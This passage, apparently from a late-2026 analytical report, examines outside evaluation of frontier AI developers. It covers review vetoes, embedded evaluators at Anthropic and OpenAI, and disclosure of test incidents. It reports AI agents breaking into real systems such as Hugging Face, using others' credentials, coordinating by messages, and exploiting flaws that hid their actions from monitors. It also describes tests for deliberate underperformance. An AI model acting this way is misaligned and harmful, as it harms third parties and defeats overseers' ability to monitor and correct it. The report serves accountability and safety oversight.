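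Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which makes it harder to veto a review without the public noticing. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, two of which find serious problems, and blocks one of those two. The public sees nine reviews, and the eight favourable ones are as reliable as they would have been without a veto. The harm comes from the missing review, which people will notice if they knew to expect it. But if an evaluator who fears a veto softens one of the two critical reviews, announcing the reviews in advance does not help, because all ten are published and the public cannot tell which one is misleading.

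METR says it wants future agreements to give developers a right to redact but no general veto.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got closer to that aim in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. The public version of the report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

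Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. An Anthropic employee had separately arranged for a METR researcher to work inside the company and attack its monitoring systems, and METR used some of the researcher's findings.

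After METR wrote its private reports, each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four companies a draft as notice one week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

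Each company had something close to a veto, because it could withdraw if it disliked its private report, and the public would never know that the report existed. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and then left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. For Anthropic's research report, by contrast, the company had a formal veto, but everyone could know about the review.

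METR also said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when it felt strongly. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

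Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good practice, but METR may have been stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. It does not say that it applied the same standard to both. Avoiding comparisons more clearly deprives readers of useful information. A customer or regulator would probably like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well, and METR was in a better position than almost anyone to tell them. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, but it says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

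### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

An evaluator that works for four competitors knows things each would like to learn about the others. A careless remark to an OpenAI employee could reveal when Google plans to release its next model. METR's defences are meant mainly to prevent such accidents, though they also limit what a dishonest employee could take.

METR gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename in all discussions, even when everyone present knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of the software it uses to run and analyse tests. Only the people working on that evaluation can open the copy, send the model questions or see its answers. Labels on documents and chat channels show how confidential the contents are, and staff can share a document outside METR only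 after marking it for that purpose.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a model's name in a calendar entry shown on a screen outside a meeting room. Denials can leak information too, because if staff said "no" whenever they had no access to a model, a refusal to comment would imply "yes". Employees may not bet on public prediction markets about subjects on which they might have inside knowledge. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

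These rules also limit what METR's staff can say about safety. They may criticise a developer's safety policy or compare test scores if they rely only on public information and say so. Except in official communications, they are asked to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has a model capable of a certain task, because a listener might reasonably assume that METR knows. The barriers can also weaken METR's own work, because colleagues can't check evidence they can't see. In the 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, only a small team could read the material at first, and METR later got the restriction relaxed to include its other core staff.

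METR wrote this account of its defences itself, but attackers have since tested them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed to the internet. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer would worry about this kind of weakness before handing over an unreleased model, so disclosing it may have hurt METR.

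### Is the access worth the silence?

Evaluators who sign these agreements argue, in effect, that the public learns more from a restricted report based on inside information than from an unrestricted one based on a public model. METR has written both kinds. It carried out twelve of the fifteen model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* in partnership with developers, and the other three with no company involvement. Those three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. METR didn't need permission to publish these evaluations, but it could test only what the companies had already released.

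There is good evidence that private access reveals things a public test would miss. During the review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions, since such penalties can teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even extensive questioning of the public model would probably not have exposed the mistake.

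Seeing a model's reasoning can change what an evaluator concludes from a test. To find out whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose, Apollo Research told it that high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI's playbook reports that in 52 per cent of these samples its private reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison samples without the threat showed such signs. The suspicion is a reason to doubt the good result, and an evaluator that saw only the answers would have missed it.

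Even with this access, METR has to trust the developer on many points, and its readers have to trust both METR and the developer. METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computation used in training.

The effect of this confidentiality is harder to measure. METR says that redactions have not changed its conclusions, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says that deeper access let it limit its estimate of risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But the people who say this signed the agreements and benefit from further access, and nobody outside can inspect the redacted passages. Some passages will also be hard to classify. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites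 an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, who said that information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. How a company trains a model to reason is an obvious example.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on publication. Anthropic could have corrected its mistake about training even if METR had published nothing. A private review can therefore make a developer safer without anyone else being able to tell.

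On balance, the argument convincingly supports keeping particular facts secret. Developers won't give outsiders their training methods if a rival can read about them the next day, and METR has learned important things by agreeing to keep them confidential. The argument is much weaker for a veto over conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR had both more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. A month later, OpenAI could block parts of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, so the veto was hardly a condition of deeper access. However, the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw silently, and they might not have taken part without that option.

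Anthropic seems to have accepted at least part of this distinction. In October 2026 it gave up any veto over METR's findings and kept only a right to limited redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

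## What changes when evaluators work inside a developer?

METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic followed a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a month earlier. In his September essay calling for slower AI development, he proposed that developers start by taking in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and people. Reuters reports that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic planned to give them access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

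On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and promised "employee-like access". OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence", and that a developer and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. The agreed access could therefore be much narrower than an employee's.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

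Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. A developer's staff may use a model long before customers do, and in that time the model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and what staff do when they see something worrying.

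Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The behaviour arose well before there was a final version to test, so a pre-release evaluation could not have caught it.

That summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to attack the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An ordinary customer could not have looked for these weaknesses, because the system monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the two nonprofits have not verified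 this.

The terms of that pilot were strict. Both researchers had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had no right to reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and had to ask for more access as they went along. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. An evaluator with standing access would probably have noticed the gaps sooner and would not have needed a new invitation to fill them. The two organisations stand by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders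 after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators and academics replied to the pledges on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In October, Reuters reported more than 200 signatories.

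The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, meaning they keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.

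The condition on transparency is the most detailed. Evaluators should be free to describe their methods, their access and the terms of their contract. They should be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. This last right could matter a great deal in a dispute over redaction, because a finding that the public can't read would still reach people with the power to act on it.

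The fourth condition forbids retaliation, such as a lawsuit or the loss of funding, against an evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion. The fifth requires access equivalent to that of the developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

On 14 October, METR made its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. That month it also described what a thorough assessment of an unreleased model would need. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions, which would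 include access to the code used to train models.

None of this addresses an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The letter offers AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, as an example of good terms, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. This gap is serious because evaluators know, while they are writing, that a company can decline to renew their agreement without giving a reason, whereas breaking a promise not to sue would be public.

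### What the developers feared

The companies' first negotiating position differed greatly from their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed.

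Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

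The companies also feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to a rival. METR's existing defences, such as codenames and separate copies of its software, protect information that a developer sends to METR. They are less useful when METR's staff work on the developer's own computers, because the secrets most likely to leak are then the ones staff remember. Someone who has spent three months watching one company train a model will have learned what worked, and will still know it when they start at another company.

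One measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they worked. This would do little about what evaluators remember, and they couldn't hold private interviews if the observer stayed in the room. Another measure was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Such a ban could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. If it applied to individuals, METR could send six people to Anthropic and different people to OpenAI, so it would lose some flexibility but could still assess both. If it applied to organisations, each developer would need its own evaluator, and there are few experienced ones. It would also be harder to learn whether one company's safeguards were worse than another's, since no team would have seen both. In METR's case, the ban evidently doesn't cover whole organisations, because METR later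 made agreements with both companies. It is unclear whether the final agreements restrict individuals or provide for observers.

### The terms the companies agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported the same day. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

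SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic has a fair reason to start cautiously with a group it doesn't know well, but this makes promotion a reward that Anthropic can grant after seeing the review, and SecureBio must earn it while Anthropic can still block what it writes. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of its business partner Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

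OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study one large run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training.

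The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's four agreements. Much of the detail about OpenAI comes from announcements by OpenAI and Apollo that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. A "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Agreement | Staff and duration | Access | Who sets the scope | Approval of publication | Grounds for redaction | Use of staff conversations |
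|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; duration unclear | Much like that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR chooses its methods, and may cover risks, incidents and practices | Not needed | Narrow categories, including the three kinds of excluded material | Staff encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues |
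| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Agreed in advance: four claims to test | No veto announced; OpenAI redacts first | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Mainly pre-approved staff; publication needs an attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, but only within that run | No veto announced; OpenAI redacts first | Confidential information | Unclear |
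| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; perhaps eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Agreed in advance | No public results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Pre-approved researchers; rules on use unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Internal workings of models during training | Agreed in advance | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Unclear |

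Anthropic's terms are close to what the letter's signatories wanted, though not identical. METR has the right to dispute redactions publicly, which it did not have after its summer pilot at OpenAI. That right includes explaining what kind of information is missing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR said in a statement carried by NDTV that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

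The letter made exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties, but Anthropic added two more. One is model architecture, the design of the network, which is an obvious trade secret. It may also affect risk, because some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The other is legally privileged information. After an accident, a company's lawyers often run the internal inquiry, which can make parts of it privileged. If Anthropic handled a serious incident this way, METR might not be able to read some of the most useful documents about it.

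METR can examine Anthropic as a company, including its practices, while OpenAI's agreements give each of its four assessors a particular question to answer. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments.

### How OpenAI's attestation rule works

Apollo will test four claims in its assessment: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Conversations with staff could provide evidence on any of these, but Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

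Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that his team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing their work. Apollo would want to report this, because nobody could be confident the models attempted nothing that weekend. It could first look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it would have its own evidence, and could publish the finding after OpenAI checked it for confidential information.

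If the records were incomplete or outside the agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm that the monitor was off, and Apollo could then publish that. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked and been refused, and explain how this limited its conclusion about internal use, but it presumably could not repeat what the engineer had said.

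A good argument for the rule is that an engineer may be wrong or may not know all the facts, such as whether a second monitor was running all weekend. A formal statement makes the company accountable for the facts, and a false one would be more damaging than an employee's mistake. Accountants likewise ask a company's managers to confirm certain facts in writing. A published refusal is also valuable, because a developer that won't say whether its monitor was on will find it hard to persuade anyone that it was.

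But the rule works badly when the conversation is the only evidence, which is often when an evaluator most needs it. People may know about a decision that nobody recorded, or a worry that a manager dismissed. To request an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it heard, and if only five people worked that weekend, OpenAI can guess who talked. The engineer will think of this before he says anything, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn in disputed circumstances.

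OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to freely. If someone not on the approved list contacts the embedded team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. This probably works well enough for routine technical questions, but poorly for an employee who wants to report something his managers would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic is more generous and encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues, but it is unclear what protects an employee whose candour proves embarrassing.

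### Can six people examine a whole company?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team of six, who have the same access as employees, to spend most of its time keeping up with incident reports, risk reviews and training records while also trying to design its own tests. Drawing on his experience of security audits, he says two auditors find real faults in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

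Others quoted alongside Krell were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said companies rarely give a third party this kind of access voluntarily, and he hoped other developers would follow. Krell would still rather have the arrangement than not, and he wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable.

How much the numbers matter depends on what the evaluators are trying to establish. Two researchers found real holes in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and one hole is enough to show that a system can fail. It takes far more work to show that there are no others. Sampling has the same limitation. If a fraction *p* of a company's transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, the chance that an evaluator reads *n* of them at random and sees none of it is

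(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one transcript in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no bad ones. Six people could read that many in a few weeks, and if they found nothing they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand. But a company whose agents produce ten million transcripts might still have nearly 10,000 bad ones. A small team can rule out common faults but not rare ones, and a rare fault may be enough for a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators choose the sample themselves, can reach every transcript and recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

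Evaluators can cover more material by having AI systems read it. METR and Redwood had to do this in the Hugging Face investigation because there was so much material, and they warned that the AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". AI agents seem useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read, but if they report nothing, an evaluator can't yet treat that as evidence that nothing happened.

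Extra staff would not fix one weakness in the bank comparison, which is that METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and banks don't choose them and can't remove them. The same is true of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, whom Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees as the model for embedded evaluators.

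### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Few people outside OpenAI seem to think so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

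Access to Slack is a good test of a developer's promise to give evaluators inside access. An evaluator who reads only formal documents learns what the company decided to write down. In internal messages, they might also see a researcher say that a test result looks wrong, or ask who approved an exception. An employee doing a risk assessment would use such messages every day.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed, given Altman's promise. Both are in dispute with OpenAI, but their accounts fit the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive"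 than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got one training run.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also tied the agreements to the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord's terms, but he takes its failure to mention Altman's pledge as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge.

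A better defence of OpenAI is that a narrow question can produce a clearer answer. Two weeks before Anthropic announced its tiers, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The four claims in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follow that design. An evaluator told to look at everything may end up with only impressions, but Apollo will have to say whether the evidence supports each claim and what it could not assess.

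That is a reasonable defence of the scope but not of the limits on access. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but it accepted less. A claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is also very broad, and Apollo could miss evidence against it that was in a channel it couldn't read or known to an engineer it hadn't met. Von Arx similarly said that employees "help you find your blind spots". By November OpenAI had agreed to some valuable investigations, but it had not kept Altman's promise.

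### What has happened since

By late November 2026, no published report was clearly based on the new access. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that appeared after METR and Anthropic announced their agreement. One, from 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other, from 5 November, covers the risks of automated research. But METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports without being embedded, and it is unclear whether it used its new access for the two new reviews. METR's summary of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring appeared on 22 October but came from the summer pilot.

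OpenAI's assessors have had little time. If they started when the agreements were announced, Transluce's six weeks will end around the new year and Apollo's four months in March 2027. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Once the assessments are published, readers will be able to see how much OpenAI redacts and whether Apollo reports any refused attestations.

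Google, Meta and xAI have done less. All three signed the White House Accord, but none appears to have named an embedded evaluator. The letter's signatories welcomed September posts by Elon Musk, who controls xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as calls to embed outside evaluators, but cited no such post from Meta. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for its pilot in the spring, and xAI has provided access and free use of its models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page.

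## What is owed to outsiders harmed by a test?

Outsiders harmed by a test, unlike people who sign an evaluation agreement or accept terms of service, did not choose to be involved. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know a test was under way. They had no contract to enforce and no chance to prepare. Courts may eventually decide what a developer owes such outsiders, but in 2026 what they received depended mostly on what the companies thought was right.

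### What a tester owes a stranger

For decades, companies have paid outsiders to break into their systems, a practice known as penetration testing. The client and the tester normally agree in writing beforehand which systems the tester may attack, whom to call in an emergency and what would make the tester stop. If the tester strays onto someone else's system, the client expects the tester to stop and call at once.

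An AI hacking test looks similar, but its target is usually made up, so there is no one to ask for consent. If the agents reach a real company instead, its owner hasn't agreed to the test and doesn't know whom to call. The tester therefore owes that company at least as much care as it would owe a client.

Testers should contain a test so that it can't reach other people's systems, and watch it closely enough to notice if it does. A tester that finds harm should tell the victim, who may need to change passwords or warn its own customers. It should also tell the public if the same fault could exist elsewhere, let someone with no stake in the outcome investigate, and repair the damage. A victim whose passwords have already leaked needs to hear the same day, whereas a red-teamer reporting a flaw may keep it private for 90 days while the developer prepares a fix.

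The review of outside testing that OpenAI promised in August also covers isolation, credentials and monitoring, but the company set no deadline for telling outsiders that a test has harmed them.

### The cases of 2026

In this table, a developer "knew" once it had connected the activity to its own agents or the tester's. A dash means that the company statements and press accounts discussed below do not give the date.

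| Case | Setting | Event | Developer or tester knew | Notice to victim | Made public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's own test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 7 days from the end of the attack to notice; 1 day from knowledge to OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Tests involving Irregular | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | At least 88 days from the earliest case to notice; 6 days from knowledge to publication |
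| OpenAI and a website | Test run by Irregular | – | 29 July | By 4 August | OpenAI, 4 August | 6 days from knowledge to publication |
| Meta and another company | Test run by Irregular | – | – | – | The Information, 5 August; Meta confirmed it | – |
| Google and three companies | Test run by Irregular | May | July | – | Google, 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked | 49 to 79 days from knowledge to publication |
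| UK AISI and several outsiders | UK AISI's own test | 25–28 July | 28 July (UK AISI); 3 August (OpenAI) | – | UK AISI, 4 August | 7 days from knowledge to publication |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | Apparently training | – | – | – | – | – |

The dates for Meta and Google come from press reports that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected on his blog.

Six of the seven cases arose in tests, but the breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, seems to have arisen in training. Rules that apply only to evaluations would not cover harm that arises in training. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in October that the company had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately if its models used the internet in ways they shouldn't.

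The Hugging Face attack had precursors in training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May. On 26 May, some of them used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was in training at the time.

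Outsiders uncovered other incidents. In September three researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May and that nobody had disclosed the attack. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found edits by OpenAI's agents, heavy traffic and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. The edits seem to have started on 12 May, almost five months before the foundation published its findings. Willison's best guess is that most of this also came from training.

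### Most of the delay comes before anyone notices

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised it was responsible for the attack, but Hugging Face had already stopped it and announced it publicly. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

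OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents taking the same hacking test that later led to the attack. They saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI shut the store down, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and resumed hacking tests the day after that. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

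In Anthropic's case, too, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. At least 85 days passed between the earliest incident and its discovery on Friday 24 July. Anthropic notified the victims the following Monday. Three days is slow by the standards of penetration testing, though Anthropic may have needed the weekend to work out whom to call. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, so they might never have found out without the review.

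A deadline that starts when the developer finds out, as in many data-breach rules, would not have helped these organisations, because it would never start for a developer that didn't read its logs. A duty to tell victims promptly must therefore come with a duty to monitor tests while they run, or at least to review them soon afterwards.

UK AISI did better at noticing the problem. OpenAI says the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and that its staff contained the activity within about an hour. Cyber Daily reports the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

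The institute did worse at containment. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and some safety filters switched off. This makes the tests more realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access too. But according to Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The institute says that the agents' attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. Even so, the agents used invented identities to write to open-source maintainers, who had to deal with the messages. It is unclear whether the institute contacted the maintainers afterwards. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the activity and one day before publishing.

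### Does the public need to know?

Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but it said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google then said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it found the target was real.

Google's reasoning has some merit. Penetration testers don't announce every mistake, and a company may prefer that nobody advertise its weak security. But the companies whose systems Gemini entered could judge better than Google whether they had been harmed. Anthropic made the opposite choice in a similar situation. It published all three of its cases without naming the victims, including the mildest, in which the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

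Disclosure by one developer can also protect another's victims. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July, which admitted to a break-in, prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and on 29 July Irregular reported a similar incident to OpenAI. As a result, some organisations learned of a different break-in that had happened in the spring.

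Google's silence probably did less damage, because Anthropic had already made the problem at Irregular public. But it did mislead people about Google. On 6 August Willison joked that Gemini needed to catch up with its rivals in accidental attacks, when Google had known for at least several days that Gemini had carried out one. A reasonable rule would be to tell the victim in every case, and the public whenever the incident harmed someone or exposed a fault that others might share. By that rule, Google should have gone public in July unless it was sure that everyone who used Irregular already knew about the problem.

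Developers can usually protect victims by leaving out their names. The case for doing so is weaker when the victim is a public body. In October Anthropic described what its agents had done on certain websites but did not name the sites. Two sources then told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

### Who answers for a contractor's mistake?

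Irregular, a commercial evaluator, was involved in incidents with models from four competing developers, who described its part differently. In a statement carried by CTV News, Meta attributed the break-in to "a misconfiguration by" Irregular. OpenAI referred to a misconfiguration in the testing environment and thanked Irregular for its partnership. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular about internet access. It said both companies could have checked the connections and read the records more carefully, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

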